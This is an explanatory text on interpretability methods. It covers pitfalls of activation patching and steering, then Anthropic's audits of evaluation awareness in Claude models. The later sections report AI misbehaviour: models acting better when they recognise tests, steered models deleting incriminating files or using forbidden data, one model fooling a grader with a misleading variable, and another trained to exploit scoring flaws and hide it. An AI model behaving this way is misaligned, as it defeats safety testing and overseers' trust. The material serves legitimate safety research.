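A patch can produce the predicted answer by triggering a computation that the model never performs on ordinary text. Researchers usually conclude from a predicted answer that the model itself uses the patched activation in the way they supposed, so they can mistake this computation for the model's normal one. The risk is greatest when they patch only part of a vector and train the patch until it succeeds.

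### Patching a single direction

Replacing a whole vector copies everything about it that differs between the two prompts. Subspace patching copies less. It changes the vector along one or a few directions and leaves the rest alone, as in several of the experiments on multiple-choice questions. For one direction, the formula is

patched = target + (v · source − v · target) v

The source is the saved activation, the target is the activation it modifies, and *v* is a unit vector. The patch replaces the target's component along *v* with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged.

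The researcher still has to find *v*. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it by gradient descent.

1. Choose a variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and build pairs of prompts that differ in it. For each pair, work out the answer the model should give if only that variable took its value from the source prompt.
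2. Patch along an arbitrary starting direction and record the probability of that answer.
3. Adjust the direction to raise the probability, keeping the model's own weights fixed, and repeat over many pairs.
4. Test the finished direction on new pairs. The share that give the predicted answer is the interchange accuracy.

The full method learns a matrix that converts the vector to new coordinates. It then swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable and converts the result back. In either form, training favours any direction that produces the right answer, even if the model doesn't normally use it.

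### How two useless directions make a successful one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a patch can give the right answer by the wrong route. In an invented example, a model chooses between "are" and "is". Its logit difference is +3 after "The keys" and −3 after "The key", and it gets the answer without using a certain MLP layer, which has two neurons. The tracking neuron's activation is +3 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones, but nothing later in the model uses it. The idle neuron would add 2 to the logit difference for each unit of activation, but its activation is 0 on every sentence.

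The activations are therefore (3, 0) for the plural sentence and (−3, 0) for the singular one. Suppose DAS learns the diagonal direction, *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2). The component along *v* is 3/√2 for the plural activation and −3/√2 for the singular one, so the difference is 6/√2. Multiplying this difference by *v* gives (3, 3), and adding that to the singular activation gives the patched activation, (−3, 0) + (3, 3) = (0, 3).

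| Patch into the singular sentence | Activation | Logit difference | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−3, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| Tracking neuron | (3, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| Idle neuron | (−3, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| Both neurons | (3, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 3) | +3 | 1 |

The diagonal patch succeeds completely, although copying the layer's entire activation has no effect. The patch turns variation in the tracking neuron into activity in the idle neuron, and no real sentence produces that activity. Makelov and colleagues call the tracking direction causally disconnected and the idle direction dormant.

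### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the John and Mary sentences, where heads in layers 7 and 8 send the position of the repeated name to the name movers in later layers. The MLP layer in layer 8 lies between the two groups but plays almost no part in the circuit. They trained one DAS direction on that layer's neurons at the last token and another on the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order, so a successful patch makes the model choose the wrong name.

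| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the layer's MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means the model favors neither name. Patching the learned MLP direction causes nearly half that fall, while patching all the neurons makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the part of the direction that has no influence on the layer's output eliminates most of the direction's effect. Such a part can exist because the layer turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no influence on its output.

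The residual-stream direction passes the same test. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer because it is a bottleneck. Information can bypass an MLP layer, but everything that earlier layers have computed at the last token must pass through the residual-stream vector being patched there.

In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue that misleading MLP directions are probably common. They expect one wherever an unused MLP layer lies between two components that communicate. The layer's input contains the message, so some combination of the layer's neurons will track the message. The layer can also write in almost any direction, so some other combination could produce the message. Makelov and colleagues could still find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

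They also learned directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL that swapped the answers to 40 pairs of facts, such as which cities the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are in. Patching along these directions had strong effects, while patching whole MLP layers did very little. They proved that for every patch of this kind, a ROME-style weight edit gives the same output at the subject's last token. This suggests why Hase and colleagues could overwrite facts in layers that causal tracing did not pick out. The edit may activate a dormant direction in a layer that never stored the fact.

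### Whether to call it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the label "interpretability illusion" and to some of the evidence. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

Their main objection is that the test for disconnected parts can also reject a direction that the model uses. They take a toy network from the original paper, whose three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the middle unit plus the last unit. Since the middle unit is always 0, the output equals x and comes entirely from the last unit. But that unit's direction also has a disconnected part, because raising the last unit by 2 and lowering the middle one by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When x is 1 and the patch comes from a run where x is 5, patching the last unit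 gives the correct output, 5. Without the disconnected part, the patch gives only 1.8, a change of 0.8 instead of 4.

Wu and colleagues also regard an interchange accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything. A large fall in logit difference can leave behaviour almost unchanged. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often have several components doing the same job, so a component that supplies half of the change matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The objection to the factual experiment is stronger, because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on that same pair. The direction may therefore do nothing more general than make the model output the other answer.

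In their reply, Wu and colleagues accept that the geometry is common but see it as part of how networks represent information. The two groups agree about where the model represents the name's position in the John and Mary sentences. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in that layer's MLP neurons.

The toy network shows that removing the disconnected part is not a conclusive test. The failure of the whole-layer patch is harder to dismiss, but it could also occur if the layer contained two real signals about position that normally cancel out, and the learned direction changed only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

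### Activations outside the natural range

In the invented example, no real sentence gives the activation (0, 3). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that partial patches often create unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. They prove that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce activations outside almost any natural region, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

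They measured the same effect in practice for DAS, for patches along an average difference, and for sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a small number of learned features. In all three cases, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ from one another.

An unnatural activation is harmless if its unusual part has no effect on later layers. It is harmful if the unusual part activates a hidden pathway, a computation that natural inputs leave dormant. The claim that a direction can control the model's answer doesn't require the route to be natural, but the claim that the model represents the subject's number in that direction does.

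As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS training that pulls patched vectors towards natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this made the patched vectors more natural without reducing accuracy. But the term reduces both harmless and harmful unusual activity, and they left open how to tell the two apart.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

Nobody knows which successful patches in an ordinary model take a wrong route, so methods for detecting them are hard to test. Liu and Chen solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) by adding hidden pathways to Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

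Each planted unit takes a reading u · x of the activity in a later layer and outputs

a = max(0, u · x − b)

The threshold *b* is slightly above the highest reading on any test prompt. If that highest reading is 4.0 and the threshold is 4.3, the unit outputs 0 on every prompt and the model behaves exactly as before. A patch that pushes the reading to 5.0 makes the unit output 0.7, which can change the answer. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off and repeat the patch. If a patch that had worked before now failed, it had depended on a planted pathway.

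They planted four kinds of pathway. The first three act through new units, one existing neuron, and 64 existing neurons, respectively, and all push individual neurons outside their normal ranges. The fourth spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, all on the residual stream.

They then compared ways of picking out the wrong-route patches among the successful ones. The table gives the range of average scores across models and tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

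| Method | Individual neurons leave their usual range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby natural activations at the patched site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting later neurons to their usual ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Limiting later activity to patterns seen in similar natural runs | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations at the patched site was often worse than chance at identifying wrong-route patches, which tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small disturbance, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. The result casts doubt on checks like the one by Kumaran and colleagues, who compared patched line-break vectors with natural ones, although Liu and Chen did not test the same measures.

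The second method in the table looks at what happens after the patch. It repeats the patched run but forces every later MLP neuron at the last token to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. It then measures how much of the decision disappears:

score = max(0, lost logit difference) / typical logit difference

Suppose a patch gives a logit difference of +3 in favour of the new answer, the limits reduce it to −1, and a typical prompt has a difference of 4. The limits lower the difference by 4, so the patch scores 4 / 4 = 1. An unusual activation that later layers don't use scores 0.

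The high scores for the first three kinds of pathway are unsurprising, because the method suppresses the activity that Liu and Chen had added. On the fourth kind, which is the real test, limiting each neuron separately worked on one task in GPT-2 small but scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in the Pythia models and on the "is" and "are" task in Qwen, but no method was reliable on Qwen's pronoun task. The method also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or through other tokens.

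### Learned directions are the main risk

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the first three kinds of pathway, gradient descent usually found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, these pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of successful patches. For "is" and "are", they did so in at most 7% of successful patches in GPT-2 small but 47–76% in Qwen. High interchange accuracy was therefore no evidence that DAS had found the model's own mechanism, even though the patches were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the method safer.

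In GPT-2 small, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers largely solved the problem. The share of successes on the pronoun task that relied on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped little when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, and nearly all of the remaining successes still used planted pathways.

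The planted pathways show what can happen but not how often, so Liu and Chen ran the range test on the original models, this time including the John and Mary task in three of them. They kept later neurons within their usual ranges and counted the successful patches that lost more than a typical logit difference. For whole-vector patches, average-difference patches and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in the GPT-2 and Pythia models and none in Qwen.

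Restricted DAS, which must avoid both the direction that ordinary DAS finds and some of the main directions in the activations, gave a different result in Qwen. On the "is" and "are" task, 49 of 154 successes (32%) failed the range test when the search had to avoid one main direction, and 47 of 155 (30%) failed when it had to avoid four. On the pronoun task, 12–14% failed. All these failures were at the last token. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes failed when the search had to avoid one main direction. Liu and Chen think the real signal in Pythia extends beyond a few directions, so the search could still find it.

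They describe the Qwen cases as candidates, because forcing neurons back into range can itself disturb later layers. Despite the near-zero rates elsewhere, ordinary patches in the original models could still depend on unusual combinations of neuron values. In the altered models, the same test caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes when individual neurons left their usual ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unusual.

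### Effects that depend on other components

Even a patch that uses the model's normal mechanism can give a misleading measure of a component's importance. Suppose components A and B are each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the logit difference is A + B + 3AB. Patching A's clean value into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from 0 to 1, while corrupting A in the clean run lowers it from 5 to 1. A's measured effect is therefore 1 when B is corrupted and 4 when B is clean.

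The extra 3 is an interaction effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the standard patching measure includes such effects, so it does not isolate what passes through one component. This happens even with exact patches, so it is separate from the errors of gradient estimates, and it is also separate from self-repair. In the John and Mary circuit, they found that the measure can miss components whose importance depends on others, or make them look more important than they are. Changing the formula or patching larger units can help, but each remedy fails in predictable ways. According to Liu and Chen's summary of the work, the interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, which is another reason to keep the two prompts similar.

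### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem because many of its methods produce plausible findings in networks with random weights.

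The paper proposes running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1 / 21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper's own experiments use probes. In BERT, probes at every layer identified the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did distinguishably better than those on the randomised models. This comparison measures what training added, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, much of which is present in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

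This control matters most for patching methods that involve training. The paper cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that sufficiently flexible versions of DAS can match almost any algorithm to a network, even one with random weights. Makelov and colleagues found the same problem on a small scale in an MLP layer with random weights, where a direction still had a strong effect when patched.

Random copies do not help when a trained network has several real routes to the same answer. In an example from the paper, components A and B both receive the same input, 0 or 1, and pass it on unchanged. The output is 1 if either component passes on a 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network perfectly when the researcher sets B to 0. A circuit with only B works equally well when A is set to 0, as does a circuit with both. Choosing the smallest circuit does not decide between A and B, because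 each of those circuits has one component.

Patching can distinguish between the candidate circuits. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A. In a large model, researchers often don't know which patches would distinguish between the candidates, and the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

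### Why ordinary patches transfer cleanly

These problems make it surprising that simple patches work as well as they do. A vector at one token can carry a whole sentence's worth of information, yet patching it can change the subject and leave the verb and object alone. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain this with tensor product representations, a theory from before the era of language models. It treats an activation as a sum of bindings between fillers, such as words, and roles, such as subject or object:

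h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each *f* is a vector for a filler and each *r* a vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, and *W* and *b* convert the result into the model's own coordinates. "The linguist will see the student" contains the bindings linguist–subject, see–verb and student–object. If the other prompt has "actor" in place of "linguist", the verb, the object and *b* cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other:

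h(linguist) − h(actor) = W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

A patch between these prompts therefore changes one binding. Zhang and McCoy tested this in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They fitted the formula to each layer's activations and used it to calculate the difference between two prompts. This let them construct a patch without running the model on both. Across all layers and tokens, the effects of the constructed patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at above 0.999.

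The match is impressive, but it does not distinguish this theory from simpler additive ones. With the role fixed, the formula implies only that replacing "actor" with "linguist" shifts the activation by the same amount in every sentence, which the simpler theories also predict. Many patches also have no effect in either version, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The sentences all followed one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs.

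Still, the account fits the rest of the evidence. A whole-vector patch between well-matched prompts inserts an activation that the model itself produced, and which differs from the one it replaces in one binding, whereas a learned direction can mix parts of several bindings with directions the model never uses.

### Checks for a patching study

Many of these checks take little extra computation, and recent papers give examples of how to run them.

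- Patch the whole vector at the same place. If a single direction works and the whole vector does not, the direction may be activating something dormant.
- Test a learned direction on words and prompts that it was not trained on, and count changed answers as well as changes in logits. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of attention heads, points out that a shift in probabilities with no change in the top answer shows only that the patch affected the model, not that it transferred a computation.
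- Patch in a random vector of the same length. In *Context Is King* (2026), the real patch always changed the answer, while random vectors did so at the chance rate of 0.14.
- Decide in advance what counts as success, and include a case where the patch should do nothing. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) required a patch to shift the log-probability gap between two answers by more than 1 when a constraint applied, and by no more than 1 when the prompt did not contain the constraint. It also shuffled the source prompts as a control.
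- Patch in both directions, and patch related components together as well as separately, to find effects that depend on the state of other components.
- Repeat any learned search on copies of the model with randomised weights, or with the labels shuffled.
- Rerun successful patches with later neurons held within their natural ranges. If the effect disappears, the patch probably relies on activity that ordinary text does not produce. If it survives, an unusual combination of normal-looking neurons could still be responsible.

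## Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5: a contrastive pair used without a circuit

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in a set of such tests, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. To find out whether this recognition, called evaluation awareness, affected its behaviour, researchers computed the differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts and subtracted them from its activations as it ran. They did not trace a circuit or search for the tokens that held the information.

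### From a contrastive pair to a steering vector

Take the prompts "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". If h₊ is the activation at the end of the first prompt and h₋ is the activation at the same layer at the end of the second, the steering vector is

v = h₊ − h₋

The subtraction cancels whatever the two activations share, such as the information that the text is in English and introduces a scenario. Every difference between the prompts remains, including unwanted ones. "Fictional" may bring novels to mind, for example, which has nothing to do with safety tests. Researchers can reduce such incidental differences by averaging over *n* pairs with different wording:

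v = (1/n) Σᵢ (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ)

Averaging over the pairs preserves the differences that recur in every pair. Differences that vary at random from pair to pair mostly cancel, and what remains of them shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so about a tenth is left with 100 pairs. If the prompts about tests are always more formal than the others, the averaged vector will also include that difference in formality.

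To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to an activation during a run:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the property of the first prompt, and a negative α pushes it away.

Steering is more likely than patching to produce unnatural activations, because it shifts an activation by a fixed amount instead of setting it to a particular value. Suppose the component along the "test" direction is 5 in a test and 1 in ordinary conversation. Patching in the component from the ordinary conversation sets it to 1 at any token. Steering by subtracting 4 also takes it from 5 to 1, but at a token where it was already 1, it becomes −3, which the model may never produce on real text.

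However, steering is easier to apply. A whole-vector patch overwrites everything the model has computed at a token, so it needs a closely matched prompt. A long scenario full of emails and files has no matching prompt that differs only in being real. With steering, researchers can make a vector from two short sentences and subtract it at every token of that scenario.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried patching on the carrot couplet. In Claude Opus 4.6, steering from "rabbit" to "mouse" had often changed the rhyme, but replacing the line break's vector with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" description did not. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they made it at the layer where earlier work had located the plan. A successful patch is stronger evidence that researchers have found the right place than successful steering is, because they can increase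 a steering vector's strength until the output changes.

### Function vectors

Language models can infer a task from examples in the prompt. If the prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", a model can follow "fast" with "slow" without being told to give opposites. In an earlier experiment, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for the activations that carry the task, and used patching to choose what to add to a model's activations.

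Their corrupted prompts contained the same kinds of examples with the outputs shuffled, so they followed no rule. For each of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, they averaged the head's output at the last token over many clean prompts for one task. They patched this average into the shuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Ten heads, mostly in the early-middle layers, had the largest effects across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

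They then added the vector at the last token of new prompts, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French, counting only questions the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Vector added | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
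| Average of the whole residual stream | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector from ten heads | 90.8% | 57.5% |

Choosing the heads made a large difference. The average of the whole residual stream also contains the task, but it barely helped when the prompt had no examples. The function vector, built from the chosen heads, raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy without examples from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence saying what a word means, the vector raised the share of completions giving the opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

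Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so the vector seems to start a computation in the layers that follow instead of supplying the answer directly. Todd and colleagues found a portable representation of the task that was enough to make the model perform it, but they did not explain that computation. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) used head sets that Todd and colleagues had released for Llama 2, and repeated the search on three newer Llama models.

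### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an audit that the company believes was the first to examine a frontier model's internal workings before release. One set of tests put models in 100 artificial scenarios where they could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against themselves. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but in over 80% of them it said that it might be in a test.

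The researchers had another reason for suspicion. They had trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare feature activations early and late in training. On these scenarios, the activation of a feature for fake or suspicious content had increased the most. They had measured activations on the prompts alone, so the increase could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about tests.

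The researchers selected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were features from the autoencoder, with labels such as "fictional content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference in activations between two prompts at the final token. One came from the pair about fictional and real scenarios, and another from a pair in which one prompt said the assistant was undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and the other said it was having a conversation with a user. They subtracted one vector at a time, at every token position.

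Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The vectors with the largest effect on harmful actions raised their rate from 0% to 8–9%, while most raised it to between 1% and 5% or left it at 0%. The effect also depended on the test.

| Test | Mentioned a test, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions, most effective vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
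| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even the highest rates were below those of Sonnet 4, whose rate on the sabotage test was over 40%. The same vectors had a stronger effect on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that do not depend on recognising tests.

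In automated audits, where another AI model played out longer scenarios with Sonnet 4.5, several vectors also increased misbehaviour. When it misbehaved, Sonnet 4.5 mostly complied with harmful instructions or went along with the scenario, and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

### Whether the steering caused the misbehaviour by another route

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen autoencoder features, scaled to the same size as the selected ones. This reduced remarks about tests less than subtracting the selected features did, and it produced no harmful actions. The researchers also excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. The control is convincing for the ten selected features, but less so for the four prompt differences, because those were not scaled to a standard size.

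A vector could also impair the model's reasoning without garbling its text. In one scenario, company emails show that the assistant has been leaking proprietary material and that it can delete the files, unlogged, before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses without mentioning a test. When Anthropic subtracted the vector for testing, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether to. Anthropic takes this as a sign that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the original refusal. But it notes that natural misbehaviour doesn't usually lack such reasoning, and that the steering may simply have made the model think less carefully.

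Alternatively, a vector might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it removes some of both. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompts do not mention good or bad conduct. This explanation is harder to rule out for the fake-content feature, which promotes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing this feature may make the model worse at recognising fraud and therefore more likely to take part in it, whether or not it treats the scenario as a test.

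One of the longer audits gave the model user data marked "do not use" and an incentive to use it. With this feature subtracted, the model wrote that using the data violated the policy, and then used it anyway. This suggests that subtracting the feature did more than make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing, though a single transcript can't show how often this happens.

The researchers also checked whether the features matter without intervening on the model. They ran the earlier snapshot ten times on each of the 100 scenarios and excluded responses that mentioned a test. In the remaining responses, the features' activity predicted harmful behaviour slightly better than chance. Evaluation awareness, as measured by these features, therefore explains only a small part of the variation between responses.

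The results make it likely that recognising tests contributed to the perfect score. They don't show how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The 8–9% figure comes from the most effective of 14 vectors, at a strength the researchers tuned by hand to produce visible effects, in scenarios designed to tempt the model.

Anthropic found no evidence that the model behaved well in order to pass the tests. It suggests a simpler explanation, that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, but says it does not yet understand the mechanism.

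### The same method in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeats the experiment with better controls. The researchers took their vectors from every layer and put them on a common scale. For comparison, they used neutral contrastive pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", to test whether any difference between two similar sentences would have the same effect.

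Two of the four evaluation-awareness vectors came from averaging over a variety of prompt pairs, and these had surprisingly little effect. Only the vector from the old single pair about testing and conversation clearly increased misbehaviour. That vector also reduced remarks about tests the most, so the averaged vectors may have captured evaluation awareness poorly. Alternatively, the single pair may owe some of its effect to incidental differences that averaging would have removed. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

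The misbehaviour was mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions. It stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. If so, the model would also make this check in real use, and subtracting the vector would make it look more dangerous than it is.

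The steering was also incomplete. On the blackmail test, subtracting the vector almost eliminated remarks about being tested, but the researchers still found signs of unspoken awareness in a fairly large share of transcripts. They detected these signs with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model. An automated pipeline generated prompt pairs for three properties: recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting the vectors derived from these pairs moderately increased misbehaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse, but the rate remained below those of unsteered Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

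### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Counting a model's remarks about tests can miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases in Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders, the pairs of models that produced the "rabbit" and "mouse" descriptions. Training rewards each pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, which favours descriptions that include what the activation contains.

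For each transcript, they sampled 50 tokens from the model's response and had another model check the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being evaluated. They flagged a transcript if even one description showed such signs. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Only on the blackmail test did the model mention being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. In one blackmail transcript, the model declined without mentioning a test, while a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

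For comparison, they flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post on the research, gives 26% for a set of standard coding problems and under 1% for conversations with users who had shared their data.

The rule for flagging makes these percentages hard to interpret. If the method wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). It can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare conditions.

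The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more often true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, because nobody can directly observe whether a model takes a situation to be a test.

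They therefore changed conditions that should affect the model's suspicion. Adding a vector for evaluation awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This check is partly circular, since a good description of an activation should mention tests after someone has added a "test" vector to it. For a more independent check, they had a model rewrite exam questions as realistic requests, such as a chemist asking for help with a lab measurement. Across 11 evaluations, the rate fell or stayed the same, although some of the drops were small enough to be chance.

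There is good evidence that the descriptions pick up some unspoken awareness, but that awareness may not change behaviour. For instance, recognising a famous coding benchmark might not affect the code a model writes. In one training episode, Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but according to the system card, the researchers did not test whether this reasoning affected the output.

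### How much understanding is enough

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the Sonnet 4.5 audit to argue for a change in how the field works. The team's Fact Finding project had failed to fully explain one kind of lookup, and the team no longer aims for near-complete reverse-engineering. It holds that partial understanding has already produced useful results. The audit did not explain how the model recognises tests, but it still showed that a safety test had become misleading.

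The team also recommends trying simple methods first, as it did in its shutdown study by reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt. It thinks researchers should adopt more complicated methods only if they do better on a task with a measurable result connected to a real goal. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations and how few features they used to do so. It learned more by testing whether classifiers built on those features worked better on unfamiliar data. Mostly, they did not.

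Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method in this way. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with the natural language autoencoder could identify this as the cause of the model's habits without access to the training data. Agents with sparse autoencoders did not reliably do better than agents without them. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a relevant feature, produced descriptions that mentioned the flawed scoring system, while one for a later layer described individual habits but not their common cause.

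Critics of the pragmatic approach reply that success on a task can hide a failure that will matter in later models. In the audit, Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote down its suspicions that it was being tested, so the researchers could infer that a vector was working when these remarks disappeared. A later model might recognise tests without mentioning them, and represent this in a way that short contrastive prompts do not capture. Subtracting the vector would then leave misbehaviour at 0%, as it would in a safe model. The financial crimes test already has this problem. Anthropic takes the unchanged 0% as a sign of good behaviour, but the rate would also be 0% if the vectors had missed whatever the model was responding to.

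Some safety questions are also about the mechanism itself. A model might behave well in a test because noticing the test reminds it of its principles, or because it is trying to pass. In the first case, a similar reminder might improve its behaviour in real use, but in the second, the reminder might only lead it to conclude that it is in another test. Steering could affect both models in the same way. It is even harder to establish that a model has no hidden goal, because it could have one that no test has revealed so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor, so methods that describe activations in words may not help.

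A broader objection is that people who make major scientific advances can rarely say in advance how the results will be used. Requiring a measurable task at each stage could therefore steer researchers away from work that would eventually explain these systems. Defenders of the pragmatic view answer that most progress is incremental, and that small reductions in risk can add up even if nobody solves the whole problem. Google DeepMind's team does not ask others to abandon the more ambitious work, and accepts that it might succeed with more time.

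Better tasks can partly answer the first objection. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently under evaluation. Researchers know in advance what such a model does when it believes nobody is testing it, so they can check whether steering reveals that behaviour. Even if it does, an ordinary model might recognise tests in a different way. The result also would not explain why recognising a test makes Sonnet 4.5 behave better. Anthropic suggests studying that question with methods that trace causes and find circuits.
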